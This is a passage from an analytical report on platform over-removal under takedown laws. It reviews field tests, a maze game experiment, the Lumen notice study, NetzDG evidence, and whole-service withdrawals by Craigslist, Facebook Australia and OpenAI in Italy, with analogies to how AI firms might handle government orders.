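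Dara did the study on a fellowship that the Centre for Internet & Society ran with Google India, and Google had an obvious interest in lighter liability for intermediaries. But he published long extracts from the complaints and replies, so readers can check most of his interpretations. The Indian Supreme Court has since changed the law, ruling in 2015 that a private complaint alone should not be enough to make a company remove content, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Landmark Intermediary Liability Decision from the Indian Supreme Court* (2015).

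Hosts have since automated much of this work. Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017), in *Black Box Tinkering*, apply the same basic method to automated enforcement, testing a host's system from outside instead of relying on what the host discloses. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, review that study together with the Dutch and Indian tests and conclude that hosts significantly over-complied in all of them.

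The British, Dutch and Indian tests took place long before the EU's Digital Services Act, so they are a poor guide to how hosts behave under it. Experiments on EU law still mostly examine public opinion, according to *Experimental Pathways in EU Law* (2026).

### Hosts that kept the material up

Three of the Dutch providers left the Multatuli text online, but only XS4ALL did so because it had examined the claim. Its lawyer replied that copyright lasts for 70 years after an author's death and that Multatuli had died in 1887. UPC refused because it could not verify that the society existed and distrusted the anonymous email address. Freeler sent automatic replies to some of the complaints and otherwise ignored them.

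XS4ALL had unusual experience. The Church of Scientology had taken it to court in the 1990s over internal church documents that a customer had published, and the Dutch courts had rejected the church's claims. During that dispute XS4ALL drew up a questionnaire that asked complainants to identify themselves, supply evidence and cover the provider's losses if the complaint proved wrong. (Nas had worked for XS4ALL until 2002 and still advised it, though she says that it got no special treatment in the test.)

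The questionnaire did not protect customers by itself. Planet Internet and Demon used almost the same one as XS4ALL. Nas returned it with a false address, the telephone number of Rotterdam's city hall and no new evidence, and both firms then told their customers to remove the page within 48 hours. At XS4ALL, someone who knew copyright law read the answers. A formal procedure therefore seems to help only if the firm also pays someone to assess the answers.

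In India, only the shopping site, F, clearly refused and left everything up. Its lawyers called the complaint, which was about nappies, frivolous and threatened to sue. F may have refused because it had good legal advice, because a marketplace can lose sales when it removes a listing, or because the complaint was the silliest of the seven.

Large AI firms are much more like XS4ALL and F than Yourhosting, because they employ lawyers and earn a lot from their main products. The removals in these tests are more relevant to small things an AI firm hosts for other people, such as a customer's shared chatbot, which the firm might delete as casually as Yourhosting deleted a home page.

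However, every complaint came from a private person whose only power was to threaten a lawsuit. A firm that would ignore an invented literary society may still obey a government order at once, so the refusals are very weak evidence of how firms respond to the state.

### A takedown game with mazes

Field tests can show what hosts do but not how they would behave under different incentives. Fiala and Husovec studied incentives directly by turning notice and takedown into a game, which 148 social science students played for money at Tilburg University in 2018 and 2019. The instructions did not mention websites or copyright.

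One player acts as the host and has 15 seconds to decide whether a maze has a solution. "Yes" stands for removing an item, and "no" stands for keeping it. The other player acts as the item's creator and has 30 seconds to study the same maze, since creators usually know their own work better than hosts do. About half the mazes have a solution, so about half the items deserve removal.

Both players start each round with 10 tokens. The payoffs copy the one-sided incentives of takedown law:

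- Removing an item costs the creator 4 tokens, whether or not the removal was correct.
- Wrongly removing an item costs the host nothing.
- Each item that the host wrongly keeps adds ten percentage points to the chance that it loses all its earnings from a set of five rounds.

Those earnings can reach 50 tokens. A host that has no idea whether a maze has a solution loses 2.5 tokens on average (0.5 × 0.1 × 50) by keeping the item and nothing by removing it.

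The creator can pay 2 tokens to object, which represents filing a counter-notice. An objection has a 25% chance of getting through. If it does, the host loses 1 token and may change its answer. Even if the host always gave way, the creator would gain 1 token on average (0.25 × 4), less than the objection costs, so a creator who cares only about money should never object.

About half the students later played a version with an outside dispute body that always ruled correctly. If an objection failed, the creator could pay 5 more tokens to complain to this body. A creator who won got the item restored and received 8 tokens from the host. Contesting a wrongful removal therefore left the creator with 11 tokens instead of 6, while contesting a correct removal left the creator with −1.

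These are the results for the final 15 rounds, when the players knew the game well:

| Result | No dispute body | Dispute body |
|---|---|---|
| Items the host wrongly removed at first | 30% | 19% |
| Items the host wrongly kept at first | 12% | 18% |
| Removals to which the creator objected | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |
| Host's average earnings per round | 9.44 tokens | 8.22 tokens |
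| Creator's average earnings per round | 7.24 tokens | 8.19 tokens |

Without the dispute body, hosts removed more than half of the items they should have kept (30 out of every 53). Creators contested few removals, and hosts changed their answer only once in the final 15 rounds. So the game produced both the over-removal and the widespread failure to object that researchers find on real websites.

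This is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because Fiala and Husovec chose payoffs that reward this behaviour. The game tests whether people follow such incentives, and the players only partly did. In theory, a host that cannot tell whether an item is lawful should always remove it, but the players kept about a third of all items. Some had probably solved the maze, and others may not have wanted their partner to lose 4 tokens. Real employees could have similar scruples about their users.

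Fiala and Husovec also cite the rise in wrong answers, from 28% in the first 15 rounds to 42% in the last 15, as evidence that hosts learned to over-remove. But harder mazes could also explain the rise. In their follow-up survey, most of the students could solve seven of the mazes from the first half of the experiment and only three from the second half. Harder mazes would produce more mistakes and also give a cautious host more reason to choose the safe answer.

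The dispute body clearly improved final outcomes, but mostly because creators used it. They took 90 of their 97 chances to complain and won 58 of those cases. The hosts' first answers hardly became more accurate. Hosts made fewer wrongful removals but seem to have kept more items that they should have removed, and the drop in total errors, from 42% to 37%, was too small to rule out chance. The body in the experiment never made a mistake, whereas a real one would make errors and take time, so the rise in correct final outcomes from 58% to 75% is probably optimistic.

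The gain is smaller when measured within the group of students who got the dispute body. Their correct outcomes rose only from 70% before it was available to 75% afterwards, which could be chance. The harder mazes in the second half may have hidden part of the benefit, so the comparison between the two groups is more reliable.

With the dispute body in place, the hosts' first answers were correct for 74% of the easier mazes, compared with 61% without it. For the harder mazes, the figures were 55% and 56%, so the threat of paying compensation did not help. If AI firms respond similarly, penalties for cutting off lawful users would make them more accurate only where they can already tell, in the time allowed, which users an order covers.

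## What removal records show about over-removal

When researchers post a lawful text themselves, they know that any removal is a mistake. Real removal records cover millions of cases rather than a few, but someone has to work out afterwards whether each item was lawful and why it disappeared. Most published figures include neither, only the number of complaints a platform received and the number of items it took down.

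### Why a removal rate is not enough

Suppose a new law takes effect, and three platforms each receive complaints about 1,000 posts and remove 900 of them. All the counts in this table are invented.

| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts complained about | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts removed | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Removed posts that were lawful | 30 | 600 | 600 |
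| Lawful removed posts that would have stayed up without the law | 20 | 20 | 500 |
| Over-removal caused by the law, as a share of removals | 2% | 2% | 56% |

Almost all the posts Platform A removed were unlawful. Platform B removed 600 lawful posts, but it would have deleted 580 of them anyway because they broke its own rules on spam or insults. The law caused much over-removal only at Platform C. All three platforms had a removal rate of 90%, so that figure doesn't reveal these differences. Judged only by the share of removed posts that were lawful, B looks as bad as C.

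Estimating the over-removal that a law causes therefore means multiplying the number of items removed by the share that were lawful, and then by the share of those lawful items that would otherwise have stayed up. For Platform C that is 900 × 2/3 × 5/6, or 500 posts.

A platform with a low removal rate may still be removing lawful posts. If 950 of the 1,000 complaints are baseless and the platform removes only 200 posts, at least 150 of those are lawful.

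Lawyers can estimate what share of removed items were lawful by reading a random sample, provided someone kept copies. Estimating what share would have stayed up without the law is much harder, because nobody can observe the same platform over the same period both with and without it. Researchers have to compare periods before and after the law, or countries with and without it, and hope that nothing else important differs. A full assessment also needs a count of the unlawful items that stayed up, since a law that causes some wrongful removals may also lead platforms to remove many unlawful items they would otherwise have left up.

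### Copyright complaints in the Lumen archive

In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined copyright complaints from Lumen, an archive to which Google and a few other companies voluntarily send the takedown notices they receive. The 288,675 notices available for May to October 2013 contained about 108.3 million removal requests, because one notice can list hundreds of links. The researchers and a team of law students compared a random sample of 1,826 requests with the material each one targeted.

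In 4.2% of requests, the targeted material did not match the work the sender said it was protecting. One request named the film *An Officer and a Gentleman* but targeted the comedy *Anchorman*. Another concerned a song by the singer Usher but targeted a film called *House of Usher*. If the sample is typical, the archive for those six months held roughly 4.5 million such mismatches, with a margin of error from about 2 million to 7 million.

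A much larger share, 28.4%, raised questions that a person would have needed to look into. Some of these requests (15.4% of the whole sample) did not properly identify the work or the material. Others (7.3%) targeted what might have been fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission, such as for criticism or parody. A few (2.3%) were not really about copyright.

These percentages measure the quality of complaints, so they don't directly show how much lawful material was removed. A flawed complaint can still target an infringing file. Paramount, for example, owned both *Anchorman* and the film it had named, so a pirate copy of *Anchorman* would have been unlawful even though the complaint was wrong. More than two-thirds of the requests targeted sites for sharing or finding files, where much of the material probably was infringing.

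Other features of the sample lower the estimates. In 26% of cases the targeted material was already gone or its site had closed, and the reviewers assumed the complaint was valid unless they had evidence against it. Google also withheld some requests it had refused, as well as repeat requests for links it had already removed.

The study did not record Google's response to each request, but Urban and colleagues cite Google's own figure for its overall takedown rate, which was 97.5%. If that rate held during these six months, Google refused only 2.5% of requests. Even if every refused request was questionable, about 26% of all requests were questionable and still succeeded. Google was clearly not treating doubt about a request as a reason to keep a link. This calculation is rough, since Google's figure may come from a different period, but a modest change in the rate would not alter the conclusion.

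The volume of requests may explain over-removal better than fear of liability does. The archive averages about 590,000 requests a day, nearly all for Google's web search, and no company could have lawyers read that many. More than 95% came through a Google programme for trusted bulk senders. Google had in effect decided that these senders were usually right and stopped checking most of their claims. Some senders did not check their claims either. The enforcement company MarkMonitor/DtecNet sent more than 57,000 requests about four file-sharing sites that had closed in 2012.

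Complaints written by individuals were no more reliable. Urban and colleagues drew a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, where the typical sender was a private person or a small business, and found 70.2% of them questionable. One person had sent more than half of the sample, and all of her requests were probably invalid. Excluding hers, 36.8% were questionable.

### Why silence does not show that a removal was right

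Counter-notices are a poor measure of over-removal because users almost never object to wrongful removals. The two samples contained no sign of a counter-notice, but that means little by itself, because American law does not require a search engine to tell a website's owner about a complaint, and owners cannot contest a removal they don't know about.

Urban and colleagues surveyed or interviewed 29 online services and six large senders of complaints, and only one respondent reported more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Some large services that handled thousands of complaints had received none. Several services said that most users know little about copyright and cannot judge the risks of objecting, including a lawsuit. A platform may therefore receive few objections because its removals are accurate, or because its users are confused or afraid.

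### What services said about playing safe

Most of the 29 services said they took material down when unsure about a complaint. Four removed everything complainants asked them to. A copyright owner can claim up to $150,000 for each infringed work without proving a loss of that size, whereas someone harmed by a false complaint can recover only proven damages and must meet a high standard of proof. One service with a careful review board described each decision to keep disputed material as "betting the company". Staff at another searched up to six times for material they could not find.

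One service contacted complainants when it thought a use was probably fair, and sometimes persuaded them to withdraw their complaints. If a complainant refused, the service removed the item anyway. Its staff had examined the claim and believed it was weak, but they did not want to bear the risk of being wrong.

But the interviews are also evidence that hosts don't delete everything people complain about. Most of the services received few complaints and had people read them. Sites that depended on loyal communities were more willing to refuse, partly because their users could leave. In 2014 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, received 21 removal requests and rejected 76% of them. Reddit received 176 and rejected 62%. Those requests may have been unusually bad, but both organisations reviewed them and accepted some legal risk by refusing.

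An AI firm that has a single order to study, about its main model, is closer to Wikimedia's position. But like Google, it has to use software to decide on millions of individual user requests.

The researchers started with the 100 most visited websites in the United States and then followed recommendations, so the services in the study were not a random sample. The services described their own behaviour, in confidence. Google helped pay for the research. Urban and colleagues say that no funder directed the work or saw the results before publication, but Google would benefit from evidence that complaints are often bad.

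### Germany's NetzDG

Copyright law protects a host that removes material. Germany went further and threatened fines. The Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017), usually known as NetzDG, applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. It covered posts that broke certain existing criminal laws, including those on incitement, threats, insult and the use of banned symbols. The EU's Digital Services Act has since replaced it.

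After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" content and generally seven days to remove other unlawful content. It could take longer if the decision depended on facts, such as whether an accusation was false, and could ask the user for a response first. It could also send a difficult case to a recognised outside body and accept that body's decision. The network had to tell both the complainant and the user the outcome and the reasons.

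The Act set a maximum fine of €5 million for most violations. For companies, a cross-reference to Germany's general law on regulatory offences raised that limit tenfold, to the €50 million maximum cited in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024). The Act contained no fine for removing a lawful post.

The penalties pushed networks only towards removal, as the over-compliance theory requires. But they applied to failures of the complaints system, such as having no proper procedure or leaving an organisational fault uncorrected, not to a single wrong decision about a post. To base a fine on a post that the network had left up, the authority first needed a court ruling that the post was unlawful. A network could therefore keep a doubtful post without risking a €50 million fine over that one decision. It could still decide that telling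 its staff to delete posts whenever in doubt was the cheapest way to avoid penalties.

NetzDG's deadlines were also less strict than their reputation suggests. The 24-hour limit applied only to clear cases, and platforms had a week or more for the hard ones. NetzDG is therefore a poor test of how firms respond to an order that is both vague and immediate. Severe over-removal under its rules would suggest worse under stricter ones, but finding little would not be good evidence that firms would remove little under an emergency order.

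### The official evaluation and the platforms' own reports

Before NetzDG, platforms often removed too little. The German government's evaluation, Bundesregierung (2020), describes checks by the youth-protection organisation jugendschutz.net in 2016 and early 2017. When ordinary users reported criminal content, YouTube deleted it in 90% of cases, Facebook in 39% and Twitter in 1%. EU rules already required hosts to remove such content promptly once they knew about it, and the companies had promised the government that they would deal with most reports within 24 hours.

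When jugendschutz.net reported the same content again in its own name, the platforms eventually removed nearly all of it, so they evidently had the means. The most likely explanation is that a complaint from an official-looking body seemed more credible, or riskier to ignore, than one from a private user. The decision rule predicts this when a firm sees little chance of punishment. Removal also shouldn't be assumed to be every platform's default, because under the same broad legal duty one company had a 90% removal rate and another had a 1% rate.

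For the period after the law, the government relied mainly on a legal opinion by the law professor Martin Eifert, the records of the office that imposes the fines, the platforms' published reports and a study of compliance costs. Eifert surveyed selected networks, campaign groups, prosecutors and lawyers, and reviewed court decisions and press coverage. Evidence like this can show whether the companies built complaint channels and met their deadlines. It is much less suited to finding lawful posts that a network wrongly deleted, because that requires reading a fair sample of the deleted posts. An absence of known cases would therefore be weak evidence that wrongful deletions were rare, for the same reason that an absence of counter-notices is.

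The platforms' reports don't show how many of the removed posts were lawful. NetzDG required any covered network with more than 100 complaints a year to publish figures every six months, including the number of complaints, the number that led to removal, and how many removals came within 24 hours, 48 hours, a week or later. Those figures cover only the first two rows of the invented table, because the law did not require a count of removed posts that turned out to be lawful, or of posts that the network restored.

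General transparency reports mostly record how companies enforce their own rules. Google, for example, reported removing more than 853 million YouTube comments worldwide in the first three months of 2023. That total does not show how many of those comments any law required YouTube to delete, or how many YouTube would have kept without such a law.

### Deleted comments in Germany, France and Sweden

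*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) comes closer, because lawyers examined the deleted comments. It was published by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression. Researchers chose 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to politicians and news media, 20 in each of three countries, and followed them for two weeks per country in June and July 2023. Software collected the comments every eight or ten minutes and recorded which ones later disappeared. Of the 1,276,731 comments collected, 43,497 disappeared.

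Legal experts from each country then judged random samples of the deleted comments under national law. The last column of this table is calculated from the study's figures.

| Country and platform | Comments deleted | Deleted comments that were lawful | Lawful comments deleted per 1,000 posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Facebook | 0.58% | 99.7% | 6 |
| France, Facebook | 1.19% | 92.1% | 11 |
| Sweden, Facebook | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4 |
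| Germany, YouTube | 11.46% | 98.9% | 113 |
| France, YouTube | 7.23% | 87.5% | 63 |
| Sweden, YouTube | 4.07% | 94.6% | 39 |

The lawful share of removed comments is highest in Germany, and The Future of Free Speech suggests that the threat of NetzDG fines could be the reason. The data do not support much confidence in that explanation, because the researchers could not tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment. They acknowledge this and treat all three kinds of deletion as one.

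They do cite reports in which Meta, Facebook's owner, said it had itself found between 88.8% and 94.8% of the content it acted on. But those percentages compare content Meta found with content users reported. They leave out comments that page owners or commenters deleted, so they can't show how many of the missing comments Meta removed.

The content of the comments suggests that much of the deletion had nothing to do with hate speech law. More than half were ordinary opinions without any insult. One Swedish comment described giving birth in 2020 with no pain relief except laughing gas. It seems more likely that the person who wrote it decided it was too personal than that a company deleted it for fear of a fine. The lawful comments also included spam, such as an offer to give away €850,000, which few people would consider a loss to free expression.

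Sweden had no equivalent of NetzDG in the study, yet 94.6% of its deleted comments were lawful too. Most deletion of lawful comments evidently happens without such a law. German users lost fewer lawful comments per thousand than French users on Facebook, but many more on YouTube. NetzDG applied in full to both platforms, so it does not explain that pattern well, and differences between the chosen channels may matter more. For example, many large Swedish news organisations had closed their YouTube comment sections, so the researchers had to use smaller organisations.

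The lawful share of deleted comments in Germany could be high because there were few illegal comments left to delete. Germans may have posted fewer of them on these pages, or filters may have caught them before the software first recorded them. The collection also followed only posts and videos from the previous 48 hours, so it may have missed many decisions that a network made near the end of its seven days.

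The Future of Free Speech concludes that the wrongful deletion of lawful comments may be a more serious problem than illegal comments left online. But its lawyers assessed only deleted comments, so its data don't show how many of the more than 1.2 million comments that stayed up were illegal. The data do firmly support a narrower finding, that far fewer than half of the deleted comments on these pages were criminal.

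### Benefits of removal

Counting wrongful removals doesn't measure a law's benefits. Jiménez Durán and colleagues looked for benefits from NetzDG by comparing groups that the law should have affected more with groups it should have affected less.

The researchers first collected tweets containing the word "refugee" and used Google's Perspective software to score how offensive each one was. After the law took effect, the average score fell by 19% among users who had been the most offensive beforehand, relative to other users. It fell by about 5% among followers of the far-right party AfD. The researchers could see only tweets that Twitter had not removed, so the fall reflects both deletions and users moderating their own language.

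If online hate contributed to attacks on refugees, the law should have reduced them most in places where many people followed the AfD on Facebook. In a municipality with one standard deviation more followers per head (a typical step up from the average), anti-refugee incidents fell by an additional 1% after the law. The effect was about twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by individuals, and surveys found no improvement in attitudes to refugees. Both results fit the idea that the law made it harder to organise attacks online.

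A separate comparison of Germany with a weighted mix of other countries that had similar hate crime trends before the law suggests that the law led to about 250 fewer hate crimes a year across Germany. That would be a substantial benefit, but the estimate is less certain than the local comparison because only one country adopted the law, and anything else that changed in Germany at the same time could affect the result. The local comparison also assumes that, without the law, hate crime trends would have been the same in places with many AfD followers and places with few. The trends were similar before the law, which supports this assumption.

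The number of users of the covered networks rose by an estimated 8.1% relative to other networks and countries. Jiménez Durán and colleagues also found no increase in talk about censorship and no decline in discussion of controversial political topics. This is mildly reassuring about chilling effects, although users who stop posting about a subject are unlikely to mention that they have stopped.

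This evidence doesn't separate lawful posts from unlawful ones. Perspective estimates whether readers would find a post offensive, and a post can be very offensive without breaking German criminal law. Some of the fall in attacks may therefore have come from the removal of lawful posts under NetzDG. If so, over-removal did some good, and accurate enforcement can't be credited with all the prevented attacks. Jiménez Durán and colleagues say that a full assessment would have to include possible harm to freedom of speech, which they did not measure.

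Two of the three authors, Müller and Schwarz, still favour moderation in their later paper, *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation* (2025), but argue that the rules should be clear, narrow and based on existing law. They also suggest that language models could soften hateful wording, which would distort online debate less than deleting whole posts. For an AI firm, the equivalent would be to answer the harmless part of a request and leave out the dangerous part.

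### Deadlines measured in hours

Several newer rules give platforms much less time than NetzDG did. The EU's regulation on terrorist content allows one hour after an order from a national authority. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act allows 48 hours after a valid request to remove nonconsensual intimate images, a duty in force since May 2026. India also shortened its deadlines in 2026.

The easiest figure for officials to collect about such rules is the share of items removed on time, but it is almost useless for measuring over-removal. A platform that meets the 48-hour limit in every case may have excellent reviewers, or it may delete whatever anyone reports.

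Over-compliance with the one-hour rule has to be measured differently from over-compliance with the other rules, because a public authority has already identified the item and judged it. If the authority is wrong and the host obeys, a lawful post disappears, but the host has done only what the order required. The host over-complies if it does more, such as deleting the whole account, removing news reports that quote the material, or installing a broad filter in the hope of receiving fewer orders. Counting the orders obeyed within the hour does not measure any of these extra steps.

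The American rule lets the platform make the first decision, as copyright law does, and protects platforms that remove material in good faith. It therefore creates the one-sided incentives that theory links to over-removal. Even so, a wrongful removal may do little harm compared with leaving a real intimate image up for another week while someone investigates. To find out how often the deadline causes mistakes, researchers would need samples of the requests and removed images, and evidence of how the same platforms handled similar complaints before May 2026.

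India allows a better before-and-after comparison because it shortened an existing deadline. If haste itself causes over-removal, lawful items should make up a larger share of removals after the change, even where the definition of forbidden content stayed the same. The effect will also depend on enforcement, since a shorter limit would hardly hurry firms like the two in Dara's test that missed the old 36-hour limit by days.

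Of these rules, the EU's looks most like an emergency order to an AI firm, because a government gives a direct command and expects compliance almost immediately. But a removal order identifies a specific item, so the host does not have to work out whom or what it covers.

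## Services and features withdrawn whole after a new law or order

A firm loses far more by closing a whole service than by deleting a post, so firms are likely to be less willing to do it. When they do, a new rule may be only part of the reason. This table sorts six responses by the four causes of withdrawal described earlier (fear of error, inability to separate users in time, breadth of the order, and bargaining or protest).

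| Case | Status of the rule when the firm acted | What the firm withdrew | For how long | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist, United States, 2018 | Passed by Congress, not yet signed | All personal ads | Years | Fear of error |
| Facebook, Australia, 2021 | Bill still before Parliament | All news for Australian users | About a week | Bargaining |
| OpenAI, Italy, 2023 | Binding on receipt | ChatGPT in Italy | Four weeks | Breadth of the order |
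| AI firms, India, 2024 | Immediate, but perhaps not binding | None of the major chatbots | – | – |
| X, European Union, 2024 | Regulator's court application | Use of EU users' posts to train its chatbot | Permanently | Targeted compliance |
| Meta, European Union, 2024–25 | Regulator's request | AI training on EU users' public posts | Nearly a year | Breadth of the request |

The list can't show how often firms withdraw services. The press reports shutdowns but rarely covers services that continue unchanged, so any collection of well-known cases will overrepresent withdrawals.

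### Craigslist and the US sex-trafficking law

In March 2018 the US Congress passed the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA. The Act made it a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to run a website with the intent to "promote or facilitate" another person's prostitution. The maximum rises to 25 years if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards the fact that its conduct contributes to sex trafficking. People injured by the more serious offence can sue for damages. The Act also weakened section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post.

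Much of the uncertainty came from the word "facilitate", which Congress did not define. A site that exists to advertise paid sex clearly facilitates it. It is less clear whether a general dating section does if its owner knows some ads are disguised offers of paid sex. The intent requirement seems to protect that owner, but juries usually have to infer intent from what a person knew and did.

The ads are also hard to judge. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, explains that sellers may describe paid sex as a massage or as "time and company". Justice Department officials told GAO that ads rarely, if ever, reveal trafficking. A federal appeals court read the new offence narrowly, as aiding and abetting prostitution, but not until 2023.

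Craigslist, the classified-ads company, took down the personals section of its US site on 23 March 2018, two days after the final vote on the Act and 19 days before the President signed it into law. Gizmodo noted that even the platonic ads were removed. In a statement quoted by KQED, Craigslist said it could not take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services".

Fear of error best explains why Craigslist closed its personal ads. The ads were free to post, so they earned Craigslist little directly, while a conviction could have sent its managers to prison and endangered the job ads that brought in money. Under the decision rule, such a firm should drop the section even if it thinks liability is unlikely. Inability to separate users probably contributed, because Craigslist had no reliable way to spot disguised ads. If it had closed only the romantic sections, those ads might have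 moved to the platonic one. Haste is a poor explanation, since Craigslist acted before the law required it to do anything.

Prosecutors hardly used the new offence. GAO found at least 11 federal criminal cases between 2014 and 2020 against people who controlled platforms for commercial sex, and only one included a charge under the new offence. Filter's *Federal Watchdog* identifies that case as the June 2020 indictment of the operator of CityXGuide.com. After FOSTA passed, prosecutors brought five other cases without using the offence (Reason, 2021). Officials told GAO that the law was still new and that older statutes worked well. GAO found only one person who had sued for damages under the new provision, and the court dismissed that case in March 2021.

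That record suggests that a severe penalty can change firms' behaviour even if the authorities almost never impose it. Craigslist did not bring back its personals even after it became clear that prosecutions were rare. This does not prove that Craigslist panicked, because in 2018 it had no way to know how rarely prosecutors would use the offence. Prosecutors may also have had fewer cases to bring because risky sites had closed or moved abroad.

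Sex workers' advocates had warned that the Act would put people in danger. Roll Call's *Advocates for sex workers vindicated in Section 230 debate* (2021) presented GAO's report as support for them, but GAO did not study sex workers' safety. *Erased* (2020), a survey by Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, provides more direct evidence. About a third of the sex workers who answered online said that violence from clients had increased.

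Only about a hundred people answered the survey online, and they had chosen to take part and were describing changes from memory. The survey also came from a group that campaigns for sex workers. A bigger problem is that federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for commercial sex ads, five days before FOSTA became law. Comparing the periods before and after April 2018 therefore can't separate FOSTA's effect from the loss of Backpage, and the survey can't show how much harm came from lawful services that closed out of caution.

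GAO had the same difficulty when it looked at policing. It found that the seizure and the Act together led many operators to move their platforms overseas and scattered buyers and sellers across many sites, which made evidence harder to gather. This worked against the Act's purpose, but it resulted mostly from the actions of operators who had good reason to fear prosecution.

### Facebook's news block in Australia

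In February 2021 the Australian Parliament was debating a code that would make large platforms bargain with news publishers over payment. On 17 February Facebook announced that it was blocking Australians from seeing or sharing any news on its service, and people elsewhere from seeing or sharing Australian news. In *Changes to Sharing and Viewing News on Facebook in Australia*, Easton (2021), Facebook's managing director for Australia and New Zealand, wrote that the company could either attempt to comply or stop allowing news, and had chosen to stop. He said that news made up less than 4% of what people saw in their feeds and that the business gain from it was "minimal". Five days later, after the government had agreed to change the bill, Facebook announced that news would return.

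Facebook was bargaining, since it restored the feature in return for a concession. Google faced the same bill and threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, but it signed deals with publishers instead. Easton described Google Search as "inextricably intertwined with news", which helps explain the difference, because Google would have lost much more by withdrawing.

There is more dispute about why Facebook also blocked so many pages that had nothing to do with news publishing. According to TechCentral, Facebook blocked the pages of the Queensland and South Australian health services, emergency services and a food bank days before the Covid-19 vaccination programme began. Just Security describes a support group for survivors of sexual abuse by clergy that lost five years of work on its news archive overnight.

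Facebook told SBS News (*'Irresponsible': The Facebook news ban has blocked official health information*) that it had taken a "broad definition" of news because the law gave no clear guidance. It promised to restore any page it had blocked inadvertently and said that government pages should not have been affected.

The Australian Parliament's *Treasury Laws Amendment (News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code) Act* (2021) defines news broadly, to include content that "reports, investigates or explains current issues or events of interest to Australians". A bushfire warning could arguably qualify. But only registered news businesses could use the code to demand payment, so blocking a fire service did not reduce what Facebook might owe. The code also applies only to platforms that the government designates, and the government had designated none when the ACCC, Australia's competition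 regulator, described the code after it took effect in March 2021.

Former employees later told Australian and US authorities that Facebook had deliberately blocked too much to gain leverage, according to the BBC's *Facebook accused of deliberately disrupting Australia emergency services*, which summarised a 2022 Wall Street Journal investigation. Leaked documents reportedly show that Facebook built a new tool instead of using its existing database of news organisations, and that it planned to start blocking before an appeals process was ready. The tool counted a page as a news provider if at least 60% of what it shared was news. A product manager wrote that the policy and legal team wanted staff to be "over-inclusive and refine as we get more information". The Verge repeats the Journal's figure of 17,000 pages that Facebook recognised it should not have blocked on the first day.

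Facebook's parent company, Meta, denies this. It told the BBC that the documents show it meant to exempt government pages but failed to do so because of a technical error. The BBC also reports that the documents suggest some effort to exclude those pages.

The instructions to be over-inclusive don't prove a bargaining tactic, because a nervous legal department might give the same instructions under a vague definition. But Facebook had little to be nervous about that week, because the bill had not passed. Its failure to use its own list of publishers is also hard to explain, unless staff thought the list was too short for the bill's definition. However, iTnews found that emergency and health agencies in Victoria, New South Wales, Tasmania and the Northern Territory appeared unaffected, which looks more like the result of a crude tool than a plan to hit emergency services. The most likely explanation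 is carelessness that suited the company, since a wrongly blocked page did Facebook very little harm and added to the pressure on the government.

### Italy's order on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the Garante's grounds: OpenAI gave people no privacy notice, had no proper legal basis for training on their data and did not check users' ages, and ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about people.

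The order took effect when OpenAI received it. It gave OpenAI 20 days to report the steps it had taken, as Liguori and Foco explain, although Fortune (2023) described this as the time allowed to comply. The maximum fine was €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, according to The Decoder. On 31 March OpenAI announced that it had disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy.

OpenAI's block of ChatGPT in Italy was hardly over-compliance. ChatGPT cannot answer people without processing what they type, so the order in effect required OpenAI to stop serving people there. Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante's board, said OpenAI had to block access from Italy. Read literally, the order covered more than the block did, because ChatGPT could still produce statements about Italians for users in France. OpenAI could sort users by location, which closely matched the order's scope, and it kept the service running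 in other countries.

OpenAI wrote to the Garante on 3 April, and its managers met the board by video two days later. On 11 April the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set out nine measures and promised to suspend the order as soon as OpenAI had carried out the first seven, which were due by 30 April. OpenAI had to:

- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and show it to users in Italy before they registered or returned (two measures);
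- let people in Italy object to the use of their data for training, including people who did not use ChatGPT (two measures);
- let people correct false statements about themselves, or have the data erased if correction was technically impossible;
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
- ask users in Italy for their age and turn away those who said they were under 18.

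The other two measures, a plan for proper age verification and a publicity campaign in the Italian media, had later deadlines.

These conditions were much easier to meet than the original complaints implied. No developer in 2023 could stop a language model from making false statements about people, and the Garante did not require this. It also accepted self-declared ages for the time being. ChatGPT was available again on 28 April (Fortune, 2023), 17 days after the Garante had said exactly what it wanted. That supports the prediction that precise instructions shorten a withdrawal, although OpenAI also had a strong commercial reason to hurry.

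Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the temporary ban with concrete improvements to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. The courts never decided whether the Garante's complaints were justified. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine in March 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), the court ruled on a single jurisdictional point and did not examine whether OpenAI had broken data protection law.

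### What Italian programmers did without ChatGPT

Because the block began suddenly in Italy and not in neighbouring countries, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky could treat it as a natural experiment. They used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to measure how much activity in Italy changed after the block, then subtracted the change in other countries over the same days.

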